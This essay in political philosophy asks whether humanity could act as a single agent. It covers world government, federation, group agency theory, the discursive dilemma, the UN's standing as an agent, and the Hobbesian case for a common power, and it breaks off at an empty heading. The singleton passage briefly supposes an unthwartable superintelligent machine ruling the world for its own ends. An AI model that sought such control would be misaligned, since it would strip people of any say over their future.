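# Could humanity become a collective agent? World state, federation and the governance of powerful technology

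## What it would mean for humanity to act as one

Some decisions affect everyone alive, and no person or institution can make them on everyone's behalf. The clearest example is whether to build a technology that could kill most people. In 1946 governments discussed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union each went ahead with its own atomic project. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig (2008) thinks the plan's drafters quietly intended this outcome. By the late 1950s the two countries had enough thermonuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles to threaten the whole human race, most of whom had no part in the decision to build them.

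World government is the oldest proposed remedy for decisions of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as the uniting of all humankind under one common political authority, and proposals for it go back to ancient times. Dante wanted a universal monarch who would settle the quarrels of lesser kings. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and other public figures campaigned for an immediate world state, believing that nothing else could prevent a third world war. Besides the practical question of whether such a government could work, there is the philosophical question of whether humanity could be a single agent. Many philosophers hold that some institutions, including companies and states, form judgements, pursue goals and act as single agents. If they are right, perhaps humanity could do so too, through a world state, a federation or some other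 arrangement.

### Interests, coordination and agency

People who discuss what "humanity" should do about a dangerous technology tend to conflate three claims: that people everywhere have common interests, that they can coordinate, and that they form one agent.

The claim about interests is the easiest to accept, since nearly everyone would be worse off after a nuclear war. But a shared interest does not produce action by itself. Craig describes the usual obstacle, the collective action problem. Several actors would all benefit if someone solved a problem, but only the one who solves it bears the burden, so each waits for the others. Climate change is one of his examples.

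People and states sometimes overcome this obstacle by treaty, habit or law, and they can do so while remaining separate agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They produce a joint effect and may even share an intention, but they still act as individuals. Similarly, two states that sign an arms treaty and keep to it have coordinated without becoming a single agent.

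List defines an agent as an entity with states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and a capacity to act on its beliefs in pursuit of its goals. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. A group agent is an organised group that meets them in its own right, over and above its individual members. List counts firms, courts, universities, churches and whole states as group agents, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment.

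Everyone now alive, organised or not, makes up the global collective. It is now closer to the pedestrians than to a firm, since its roughly eight billion members have no procedure for reaching a judgement and no body to carry one out. Size alone does not seem to settle whether it could be an agent, though. Shussett's *Group Agency* puts all of humanity at the upper end of the range of groups examined in social ontology, the study of what social things exist and how they are built. The title question is whether humanity could become an agent, and a person can accept the claims about interests and coordination while denying that it could.

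It is also unclear how much humanity needs agency in order to steer. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, takes the spread of farming as a case where nobody steered. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and Assadi thinks that most people would probably have declined the change if anyone had been able to offer them the choice. (This is one plausible reading of the prehistory, which Assadi does not present as settled.)

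Assadi names three conditions under which competition might not decide matters in this way again: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a military advantage for defenders so large that each community could ignore its rivals. Of these, only a world government looks much like an agent. Assadi also counts a choice as humanity's if it is made by the leaders of a world government, or by some group of people who at one point set the goals of very capable AI systems. Such a choice would settle humanity's future, but it is a stretch to say that humanity made it.

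### From Weber's state to a world state

Discussions of a world state usually start from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of an ordinary state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) argued that a state can be defined only by the means peculiar to it, physical force, and not by its ends. A community of people is a state if it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a given territory. Other institutions and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits.

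Sovereignty is the corresponding idea about authority. The core meaning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* is supreme authority within a territory, where authority means a right to command and to be obeyed and so amounts to more than the power to compel. Internal sovereignty is this authority over the people inside the borders. External sovereignty is freedom from interference by outsiders, and it depends on recognition, that is, on other states' acceptance of the state as having legitimate standing. In a world where every state is externally sovereign, no authority stands above them. International relations scholars call that condition anarchy. They mean the absence of a common superior, and anarchy in this sense can be quite orderly. (Weber used the word for something more drastic, a condition in which no institution uses force at all.)

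Weber's formula must be adapted to fit the whole world. It refers to a given territory, which in practice has meant one territory among others, whereas a world state would have no foreign border and no neighbour to recognise it. The best-known adaptation, in the political scientist Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), defines the state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a *society*, and treats recognition by other states as inessential. Wendt derives four features from this definition. The people who control force must act as a team, unable to decide independently of one another. Those subject to the state must regard its power as right, which rules out a gang that governs by fear alone. The state must have the exclusive right to enforce the law. Finally, its members must be able to act consistently as a single agent,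 which in Wendt's view requires a shared sense of being a "We" to which they will subordinate their private judgement.

Weber's sentence does not include this last feature, so a body could hold the only legitimate force on Earth and it would still be an open question whether humanity had become an agent. Wendt's wording makes a world state an agent by definition. Anyone who argues from a world state to a world-level agent, meaning any body that could form judgements and act for humanity as a whole, therefore has to defend that step separately and cannot rely on the word "state" to establish it.

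According to Wendt, a world state would require three changes. States would have to stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats and expect to settle their disputes peacefully. They would have to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would also have to give up sovereignty over security by accepting a common procedure whose decisions about the use of force bind even states that disagree.

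In Wendt's version of a world state, countries could keep control of their culture, economy and local politics. They could also keep their armies and enforce common decisions by commission, perhaps along the lines of the NATO alliance. No single leader would need to have the final word. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, a talk at Hiram College, summed up the idea in a slogan: no violence at the national level without authorisation from the United Nations.

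### World state, federation, confederation, singleton

A world state is a single body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised force over the whole world. None has ever existed. Wendt's closest example is the European Union, which he says would be a world state if it were completed and extended to the whole globe. In 2003 he thought the Union was already not far from meeting the requirements within its own region. That seems too generous, because his definition depends on control over armed force, and he acknowledged in the later talk that this is where EU members have given up least. Craig points out that the Union had no power to stop Britain, then a member, from taking part in the Iraq war.

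A federation divides powers between member units and a common government, typically under a constitution that neither side can alter alone. Both levels act directly on citizens. Switzerland and the United States are the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003). A confederation has a weaker centre, and its members stay sovereign. They may leave, they can veto many decisions, and the centre has only the authority they delegate to it. The centre's decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly, and it often has no revenue of its own. The North American states were a confederation between 1776 and 1787. Their common government was too weak to enforce law, organise defence or secure trade among the states, and the 1787 convention called to revise the arrangement proposed a federation instead.

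These labels can overlap because "world state" describes who controls force, while "federation" describes how a centre and its members share powers. A world federation whose common government alone could authorise war would also be a world state, and Wendt's decentralised version comes close to that. A world confederation would not be a world state, because its members could refuse its decisions or leave. Older texts sometimes use "federation" differently. The "federation" of free states that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 was to have no coercive power over its members, so it would now be called a confederation.

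The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a looser notion, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify, and a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself might too. Bostrom groups these together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races in new weapons. He describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, but neither came close to having the powers in his definition.

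A singleton need not be humanity acting as one. A machine that ruled the world for its own ends would be a singleton and an agent, but it would not be humanity. The universal moral code is a harder case. Bostrom counts it as an "agency" in a broad sense, while List's example of the villagers suggests that people who coordinate perfectly may still not form a single agent. It is also unclear whether humanity acting as one would always be a singleton. Wendt's minimal world state would leave taxation to separate countries, and it would count as a singleton only if the ability to take control is enough, even when nobody ever uses it.

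### What exists now

About 200 states divide the Earth's land among them, and no other form of polity has ever covered all of it. Each state decides for itself whether its security requires force, which makes each, as Wendt puts it, the judge of its own case. The Charter of the United Nations prohibits attacks on a state's territorial integrity and political independence and sharply restricts intervention, so it protects sovereignty as well as limiting war. The United Nations has no army. Its Security Council can authorise force, but member states have to supply the troops, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto a decision. Great powers turned to the Council over the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, and Wendt sees in this the beginnings of a collective authority over violence. But powerful states have still been able to fight without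 the Council's authorisation, as they did in the Kosovo and Iraq wars, which Wendt admits do not fit the pattern.

Treaties have also created specialised bodies with narrow powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material that states have placed under its safeguards and can report a breach to the Security Council, but it cannot force a state to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for the gravest crimes and relies on states to arrest them. States can also leave treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Integration has gone much further in the European Union, whose members, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, are no longer fully sovereign over trade policy and in many cases currency.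 Some writers see the beginnings of a world government in these institutions. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition. Wendt allows that the United Nations could already be called a world state if the definition did not require a monopoly on force.

### Five views

Writers disagree about whether a world-level agent should replace this order and whether one will. On the contract view, which the Abbé de Saint-Pierre applied to the princes of Europe in 1713, states need a common authority for the same reasons individuals do. Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take one or two centuries. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues for a federal world republic built to restrain power, including its own. Supporters of "global governance", such as David Held and Anthony McGrew, want stronger international institutions and think states can coordinate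 through them without a single agent above them. Those who reject any world-level agent consider it unattainable, unnecessary or, as Kant feared, a despotism nobody could escape.

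## How a state or other institution can act as a single agent

Whether humanity could become an agent depends partly on how any institution becomes one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-developed account in a 2011 book. Their account is functional, meaning that a system counts as an agent because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of.

### What a group has to do

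List's definition of an agent, which requires beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, fits some very simple things. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes a robot whose only goal is to set fallen cups and bottles upright on a table. It registers each object's position and size, adjusts its reach and grip to suit, and mostly succeeds under normal conditions. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit denies that it is an agent because the circumstances it copes with hardly vary. He calls the ability to pursue a goal across varied circumstances purposive flexibility, the first of his five elements of group agency.

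The robot presumably has no inner life, so on this account a group can be an agent without one. It needs only something that functions as beliefs and goals. In a state, intelligence assessments, statutes and standing orders function this way when officials act on them, so the state needs no mind beyond those of its officials.

People can act together without meeting even this first condition. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain and save a drowning child. We can only guess what such helpful individuals would have worked out if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, because the group had a plan for one rescue and no procedure for making further plans. A state has such procedures, and they usually settle who would decide how to respond to a flood or an invasion, even after an election replaces most of the people involved.

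### Acquiescence and an authorised voice

Ants and bees form colonies that behave like single agents, but each insect does its part more or less mechanically. Pettit assumes that nothing could mobilise people this way without their knowledge. Human members have to know that they are contributing to the group and go along with it. This is his second element, individual acquiescence. They do not have to like it or have a decent alternative. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving acquiesces in this sense, and so, presumably, does a conscript.

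Collins uses a similar condition in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations* to work out who belongs to a state considered as an agent. Most British citizens belong because they generally abide by the law, even if they sometimes break it and even if coercion explains their obedience, but small children and committed anarchists do not. On her account, a dictatorship is still an agent, but its members may be only the ruler and a small circle of officials. A world-level agent could likewise rule everyone while having very few members, and it would be odd to describe its actions as humanity's.

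Pettit's third element is an authorised voice, which gives members something definite to go along with. He takes the idea from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In the simplest case, the members accept one spokesperson, who announces the group's aims and its view of the facts and assigns people their tasks. The spokesperson's announcement creates the group's belief, rather than reporting one it already had, because the members are disposed to act on what is announced. For example, when a government with the authority to declare war does so, the state is at war, whatever most citizens think.

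Pettit admits that a group with a lone spokesperson is a doubtful case of group agency, since one could equally describe it as a powerful individual with many helpers. Most groups need a voice that their members construct together. This is the fourth element, and it is harder to achieve than Hobbes thought.

### Three blocs vote on a ban

Majority voting, which Hobbes supposed a group could follow, can leave the group with inconsistent positions. Suppose that a world assembly consists of three blocs with equal votes. All three agree that the assembly should ban a certain technology if, and only if, the technology could cause a catastrophe and a ban would work. Bloc A believes both. Bloc B fears a catastrophe but thinks that cheats would evade any ban. Bloc C thinks that a ban would work but sees no danger. A majority therefore believes that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and a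 majority believes that a ban would work, but only Bloc A supports a ban.

| Invented case | This technology could cause a catastrophe | A ban would work | So we should ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but the majority votes are inconsistent because the assembly accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them under the assembly's own rule. An official would have no coherent policy to carry out. A group in this position has to choose between following its members' votes on every issue and being rational as a group, a choice Pettit calls the discursive dilemma.

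List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace the problem to legal scholars who studied courts with several judges. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. A majority finds that there was a valid contract, a different majority finds a breach, and only one judge finds both. The defendant therefore wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on the two issues separately.

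The votes can take place months apart. List and Pettit also describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Any body that settles related questions over several years runs the same risk.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that majority voting is not specially to blame. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge two separate propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgements are complete (for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the person never accepts both) and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from the judgements already accepted). List and Pettit look for a procedure that turns these individual judgements into group judgements with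 the same three properties, and they impose three conditions on it:

- *Universal domain.* The procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- *Anonymity.* The result would be the same if the members swapped views with one another.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

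No procedure satisfies all of this. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group must treat two propositions alike if equally many members accept them. In the invented case, let P be "this technology could cause a catastrophe" and Q be "a ban would work", so that deciding on a ban amounts to accepting "P and Q". Two blocs accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q", so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and therefore P, which it did not accept.

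The same argument works for any larger odd number of voters. We can add voters in pairs, with one who accepts both P and Q and another who rejects both, and the three totals stay equal. With an even number, the voters can split evenly between "P and Q" and its negation, and then the group must accept both or neither.

This means that no procedure of this kind can guarantee that a group won't contradict itself, not that groups often do. Systematicity is the obvious condition to question, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. But according to Pettit, later results show that a similar problem is liable to arise for roughly any procedure that derives the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue.

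### Ways out, and what they cost

Real institutions do reach consistent decisions, but they give something up to do so. The assembly could vote only on the two premises and deduce the rest. This premise-based procedure breaks systematicity, because the assembly votes on some propositions and deduces others. It would also lead the assembly to adopt the ban, which two of the three blocs oppose.

Voting on the premises can even commit a group to a decision that every member opposes. In another example from List and Pettit, workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would be effective and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the purchase. But each question gets a majority of yeses, so voting on the premises would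 commit them to buying the device. There is also no neutral way to pick the premises. Bloc B might be more certain that a ban is a mistake than of anything else, and want to reason backwards from there.

The members could instead delegate to one person or a small committee, with the power to decide everything or only to step in when the votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. Company directors have roughly this sort of implicit authority, and shareholders can revolt against it. Delegation breaks anonymity, since some people's judgements then count for more than others'. In a world assembly this would be a serious drawback, because the delegates would decide the outcome whenever the blocs' votes conflicted.

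Pettit thinks the easiest fix is a feedback procedure he calls a straw vote. The members vote on each issue as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. If it fits, it stands for the time being. If it doesn't, they identify the votes that clash and discuss which to give up. The assembly would notice the clash when it voted against the ban. It might then revise its view of the danger or of the ban's prospects, or accept the ban. Whichever it chooses, it has to reverse at least one of its original majority votes, so this procedure also gives up systematicity. The members may also fail to agree. Pettit accepts that a group in which nobody will revise a vote has failed as a group and might have to dissolve.

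A group can also give up completeness and have no collective view on some questions. List and Pettit report that when a group votes on k propositions, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions. For the three propositions in the invented case, this means more than two thirds. None of them gets it, so the assembly would have no position on the danger, the ban's prospects or the ban itself. List and Pettit expect that most groups would get nothing done if they could decide only when their members largely agreed.

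None of these measures is needed if discussion brings the members' views close enough together. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are to one side of all the opponents. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three blocs cannot line up like this in any order.

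If discussion does not resolve the contradictions in a group's views, a group that still repairs them ends up with at least one view that most of its members rejected when they first voted. Pettit describes such a group as having a mind of its own, meaning only that the members follow a procedure whose results differ from their own opinions on some issues. States have many devices that could resolve contradictions, such as cabinets that must agree on a single position and courts that strike down laws that conflict with the constitution.

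### Commitment

The last of the five elements, a capacity for commitment, follows from the other four. A person who reports an intention and then does something else commonly makes one of two excuses: that she was wrong about her own mind, or that she changed it. Pettit says a speaker who gives up the first excuse makes an avowal, and one who gives up both makes a pledge. A group cannot use the first excuse, because its voice creates its attitudes and so cannot have misread them. It can also give up the second if the trust of others is valuable enough to make it keep its word.

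A state that ratifies a treaty makes a pledge of this kind. In Pettit's view, groups can pledge intentions but not beliefs, because beliefs have to follow the evidence. A state could pledge to enforce a ban on a technology, but not to keep believing that the technology is dangerous. If it stopped believing this, it might comply with the treaty only to protect its reputation for keeping promises.

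### Wendt's case that states are real persons

List thinks that describing a state as an agent is more than a convenience, as Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. List holds that social scientists represent firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents and could not make sense of their behaviour otherwise. The strongest objection Fourie records comes from Velasquez, who argues that actions always originate in individual members. Velasquez also argues that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, so a corporation has them only "as if". The disagreement is largely over whether having a belief requires consciousness, and the functional account assumes that it does not.

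Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, defends the realist view that states really are persons. He observes that nearly every school of international relations personifies the state, and that most scholars, if pressed, call this a useful fiction. His first reply is that theories that credit states with beliefs and interests work so well that it would be a miracle if they referred to nothing real. This argument seems weak, since false assumptions can predict well too. Navigators, for example, find their position by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere around the Earth.

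His other arguments are five objections to reductionism, the view that a state's intention is nothing more than the interlocking intentions of individuals who know about one another's. First, the analysis is circular, because citizens' intentions already refer to the state. Second, groups can intend things that no member personally intends, for instance when members go along with a policy because of a decision rule. Third, a group intention, such as the American intention to invade Iraq, can persist while the people who hold it change. Fourth, no individual can carry out wars or sanctions alone. Fifth, people can only intend what they control, and no individual controls a group.

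Wendt calls the point about wars and sanctions "arguably decisive", but it seems to apply also to groups that are not agents. No single person on Pettit's beach could have formed a human chain, yet the rescuers were not a group agent. The argument from decision rules is better, because the discursive dilemma provides real examples, such as the pay sacrifice that no worker supports.

Wendt concludes that a state's intentions depend on those of its members without being reducible to them. Two states whose members had identical intentions would themselves have identical intentions, but a state can keep the same intention even after all its members have been replaced. This conclusion falls short of making the state a person in the full sense, which would also require it to be a living organism and conscious. Wendt thinks that, if everything is ultimately physical, states can at most be superorganisms,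 like beehives, and cannot be conscious.

On Wendt's view, a world body would become an agent through its internal structure, specifically a central authority that can impose binding decisions on its members. International organisations mostly lack such an authority, and he considers them less capable of agency than states. If humanity acquired the right structure, its intentions would be as real as a state's, even with no outsider to recognise it. Wendt also acknowledges that if states are real persons, they may have claims that compete with those of individuals, and that people have used such claims to justify fascism and war. A world-level agent could make the same claims against everyone at once.

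### Hobbes and the state as a character

Pettit finds an early theory of group agents in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In *On Sean Fleming*, an online colloquium about his book *Leviathan on a Leash*, Sean Fleming thinks this is a misreading. Hobbes used "person" both for a representative, such as a lawyer, and for the one represented, such as the lawyer's client. In theatrical terms, the representative is an actor and the one represented is a character. Fleming argues that Hobbes's state is only ever a character, and that the sovereign is the actor who plays it.

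Hobbes compares the state to a bridge. A bridge cannot want or do anything, but it can have rights and obligations if someone has the authority to act as its overseer. According to Fleming, Hobbes thinks the state has no more agency than the bridge. The sovereign wages war, signs treaties and borrows money, and these acts count as the state's because the subjects have authorised the sovereign to perform them in its name.

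Fleming argues that we need the idea of the state, and not just of governments acting for their people, because obligations outlast both. If a treaty bound only the government that signed it, it would lapse with the next government, and if it bound only the citizens then alive, it would lapse as they died. So subjects authorise representatives, who act for the state and not directly for the subjects. The state in turn distributes the benefits and burdens of membership among its subjects, such as protection, taxes and military service. Fleming admits that the burdens often fall on people who did nothing to deserve them, such as young Greeks who suffer for debts that earlier governments took on.

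Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes meant this. *Leviathan Inc*, a study of how his idea of a person changed, rejects readings in which the state comes into being as a fiction that someone represents. Crignon, in *On Sean Fleming*, objects that Fleming's amendments commit him to claims that Hobbes denied. Fleming openly discards a large part of Hobbes's theory, the belief that political authorisation is unanimous, unlimited and irrevocable. But his own theory of the state could be correct even if it misreads Hobbes.

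If this account is right, humanity could become a person without becoming an agent. It would need an authorised representative, perhaps a single official, but no procedure for forming its own judgements. Fleming (2021), in *The two faces of personhood*, remarks that if there are any corporate agents in Hobbes, they are representative assemblies and not states. By the same reasoning, a world assembly might be an agent, while humanity would be the person it represented. This would be much easier to arrange than what Pettit or Wendt requires, but also easier to abuse. The representative's decisions would count as humanity's and could bind people who are not yet born, so it would matter most who had authorised the representative and whether they could withdraw that authority.

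### Testing the United Nations and the global collective

The United Nations has members, officials and declared purposes, so it is the obvious candidate for an existing world-level agent. Collins argues that it is an agent and that its Security Council is another, nested inside it. Her standard is easier to meet than Pettit's five elements, since she counts as a group agent even five friends at the beach who settle by conversation where to put their towels and where to have lunch.

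The first question is whether the UN has purposive flexibility. It has broad goals, chiefly peace and security, and procedures for turning them into decisions about particular conflicts, but those procedures often produce nothing. Collins quotes the international relations scholar Chris Brown, who thinks that because of the veto the UN and its Council will much of the time "simply be unable to act". Pettit requires flexibility only within the range of situations a group is organised to handle, and one could say that the UN's range excludes whatever a permanent member is determined to block. On that reading the UN meets the condition, but it may be useless in the gravest cases, since all five permanent members have nuclear weapons.

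The UN formally does well on acquiescence, because each state agrees on joining to abide by its decisions, sometimes with reservations. But the UN can act only if its members carry out those decisions, and they give it limited attention. Collins cites research by Frances Harbour on six humanitarian interventions, which found that states did not base their decisions on the evaluations of international organisations in any of the six. Collins compares a state's reservations to lawbreaking, which does not stop a country from being an agent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the UN's members control all the armed force it can call on, whereas lawbreakers seldom control most of a country's armed force.

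The Security Council is authorised to speak for the UN. Its vote to adopt a resolution creates the UN's position rather than reporting one the UN already held. But the General Assembly and the Secretary-General also speak in the UN's name, and they may disagree with the Council. The Council may be a better candidate for agency than the UN as a whole.

The members also settle what the Council says by bargaining over a text until enough of them can accept it. Collins points out that even the United States cannot be sure of getting the decision it wants. The veto lets a permanent member block a resolution but not force one through. In List and Pettit's terms, the veto gives up anonymity, because five members count for more than the rest, and completeness, because the Council has no judgement on many questions. The Council also has no formal equivalent of the straw vote, and depends on its members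 to notice when a new resolution conflicts with an old one.

Commitment is the UN's weakest point as an agent. During the war in Bosnia, the Security Council set up "safe havens" but did not protect them, and Srebrenica, one of them, fell in 1995. A 1999 UN report assigned part of the responsibility to the Council, the UN Secretariat and the mission in the field. Pettit would expect a group with the capacity for commitment to own up in this way to a failure it cannot excuse. But the Council's pledge was of no use to the people of Srebrenica, because they could not rely on it.

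The UN therefore seems to be an agent, though a feeble one, and one whose members are states and not people.

Humanity as a whole does not act as a single agent in this way. If an asteroid were heading for the Earth, we could only guess what particular governments and space agencies would do, as with the rescuers on the beach. People mostly obey the laws of their own countries, but there is no worldwide procedure for them to acquiesce in. Many people claim to speak for humanity, but humanity has authorised none of them, nor has it formed a voice by voting. A global poll might find one majority that fears a technology, another that thinks a ban would work and a third that opposes a ban, and nobody would be responsible for resolving the contradiction. Without a voice, humanity cannot avow or pledge anything.

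Some writers have nonetheless tried to treat humankind as a subject in its own right. In *A World of Persons*, Gade Viksand (2023) finds that these attempts have largely failed, and links the failure to the habit in international thought of counting something as a subject only if it can think and act rationally as one.

The 1999 report also blamed "the international community as a whole" for Srebrenica. Collins replies that neither the international community nor humanity is an agent, because neither has a procedure for deciding anything. She adds that no agent can act on behalf of something that is not an agent. If so, even a much stronger UN could not act for humanity until humanity became an agent. Hobbes's bridge, as Fleming describes it, would be a counterexample, because its overseer acts for it although it has no beliefs, goals or procedures.

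## The case that states need a social contract as individuals do

Humanity has no procedure for acting as a single agent, but it may have good reason to create one. The best-known argument for doing so comes from the social contract tradition, in which people without a government agree to form one because none of them is safe until they do. The domestic analogy is the inference that states need a common government for the same reasons individuals do. Hobbes supplied most of the reasoning in *Leviathan*, although he did not think it led to a world government.

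### The argument step by step

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. Neither can trust the other, so the safest course for each is to strike first and overpower anyone who might become a threat. People who would be content with little have to do this too, because they would not last long if they only defended themselves. Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel, competition, mistrust and glory, and mistrust is the one that draws peaceful people into conflict. He uses "war" to mean any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

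The argument can be stated so that it applies to persons and states alike:

1. Without a common power over them, all parties must arm against one another.
2. All of them would be safer if all disarmed.
3. No promise to disarm is reliable unless someone can enforce it.
4. So each party has reason to submit to a common power, provided that the others do so too.

The proviso comes from Hobbes, who thinks that reason tells us to give up our freedom to harm others only if they are willing to do the same, since anyone who gave it up alone would become prey. He says of unenforced promises that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

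### Two states and a penalty

The reasoning is easier to check in a simple game where two states each choose whether to arm or disarm. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the state concerned.

| No common power | State B disarms | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| State A disarms | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A arms | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

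If B disarms, A gets 3 by disarming and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by disarming and 1 by arming. Each state therefore does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both arm and get 1, although both would have got 3 by disarming. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the outcome an equilibrium because neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Signing a treaty makes no difference if it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

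Now suppose that a common power takes 2 points from any state that arms.

| Penalty of 2 for arming | State B disarms | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| State A disarms | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| State A arms | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Each state now does better by disarming whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to disarm. Any certain penalty above 1 would have this effect, because a state gains 1 by arming in either column of the first table. If the common power caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be above 2. When both states comply, neither is penalized, and each is 2 points better off than it was without a common power.

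The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. John Rawls and David Gauthier read Hobbes that way, but *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* defends a rival reading. In an assurance game, each state likes mutual disarmament best and arms only for fear that the other will. Changing the 4s in the first table to 2s produces such a game. Mutual disarmament is then an equilibrium even without a penalty, but so is mutual arming. If a state thinks the other will disarm with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from disarming and 1 + *q* from arming, so it should disarm if *q* is more than one half. States in this position need good information about one another more than they need a ruler, which weakens the contract argument. However, Hobbes describes both people who would gladly live within modest bounds and people who enjoy conquest for its own sake, and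 a state often cannot tell which kind of neighbour it has.

The penalty in the second table requires less than the common power Hobbes wanted, which was a person or assembly able to reduce everyone's wills to one. A body that only punished breaches of a single treaty would change the payoffs just as well. But to punish the strongest state, it would have to be stronger than that state or able to count on enough help from others, so even this narrow version seems to require a great deal of force under common direction.

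### Why Hobbes left states out

Hobbes thought that states were in a state of nature with one another, and he used them as evidence that the condition exists. Kings, he wrote, are always in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he added that misery does not follow, because rulers "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". People in a well-armed state can plant fields and build houses even while rulers threaten one another, whereas a person with no government has little reason to do either, since someone else may seize the results.

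Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, finds a similar difficulty in plans for total disarmament. States that gave up their armies would still want forces to keep order at home. Those forces would then matter in relations between states, and some of the old danger would return. Few of us would give up all internal security to avoid this, so states cannot disarm as completely as individuals can, which is a problem for the second premise. A supporter of the contract could answer that the common power need only take away weapons that are of no use for keeping order at home, but this answer works better for missiles than for infantry, which states can use for that purpose.

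According to Bull, a covenant among sovereigns does not seem to have occurred to Hobbes. This omission is not clearly inconsistent, because one of the main reasons his individuals unite is to form a group large enough to resist attack from outside, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. Hobbes did approve of looser leagues between commonwealths, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling lawful, and also profitable for as long as they last. The encyclopedia also finds in his work the first argument that a world state is unnecessary.

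### Saint-Pierre's plan and Rousseau's verdict

The Abbé de Saint-Pierre extended the contract to states in his *Project for Making Peace Perpetual in Europe* (1713). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that the princes of Europe form an irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress to settle all their disputes. Any prince who broke the treaty or defied the congress would become a public enemy. The others would attack him together and share the expense.

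The threat of a joint attack works like the penalty in the second table, but the members have to carry it out themselves, and each would prefer to leave the fighting to the rest. The threat is also least convincing against a prince strong enough to resist the others.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, writing about the plan in 1756, thought it perfectly rational. He said that if this commonwealth of Europe existed for a single day, it would last forever, because experience would convince people that the common good served their own interests. Similarly, in the game with a penalty, neither state has any reason to leave the agreement once both have joined.

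But Rousseau did not expect the princes to join. He thought that existing societies had corrupted people so much that they could hardly see their real interests, and that "to be sane in a world of madmen is itself a kind of madness". A prince who followed Saint-Pierre's rules alone would be like the state that disarms while the other arms, which gets a payoff of 0. Rousseau concluded that only a revolution could establish such a federation, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

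Rousseau also took less comfort than Hobbes in people living in separate states. He argued that by forming states, people had guarded against private wars but started national wars "a thousand times more terrible". His remedy was to reform each state from within, because he believed that well-governed societies would have no cause to fight.

### Nuclear weapons and equality between states

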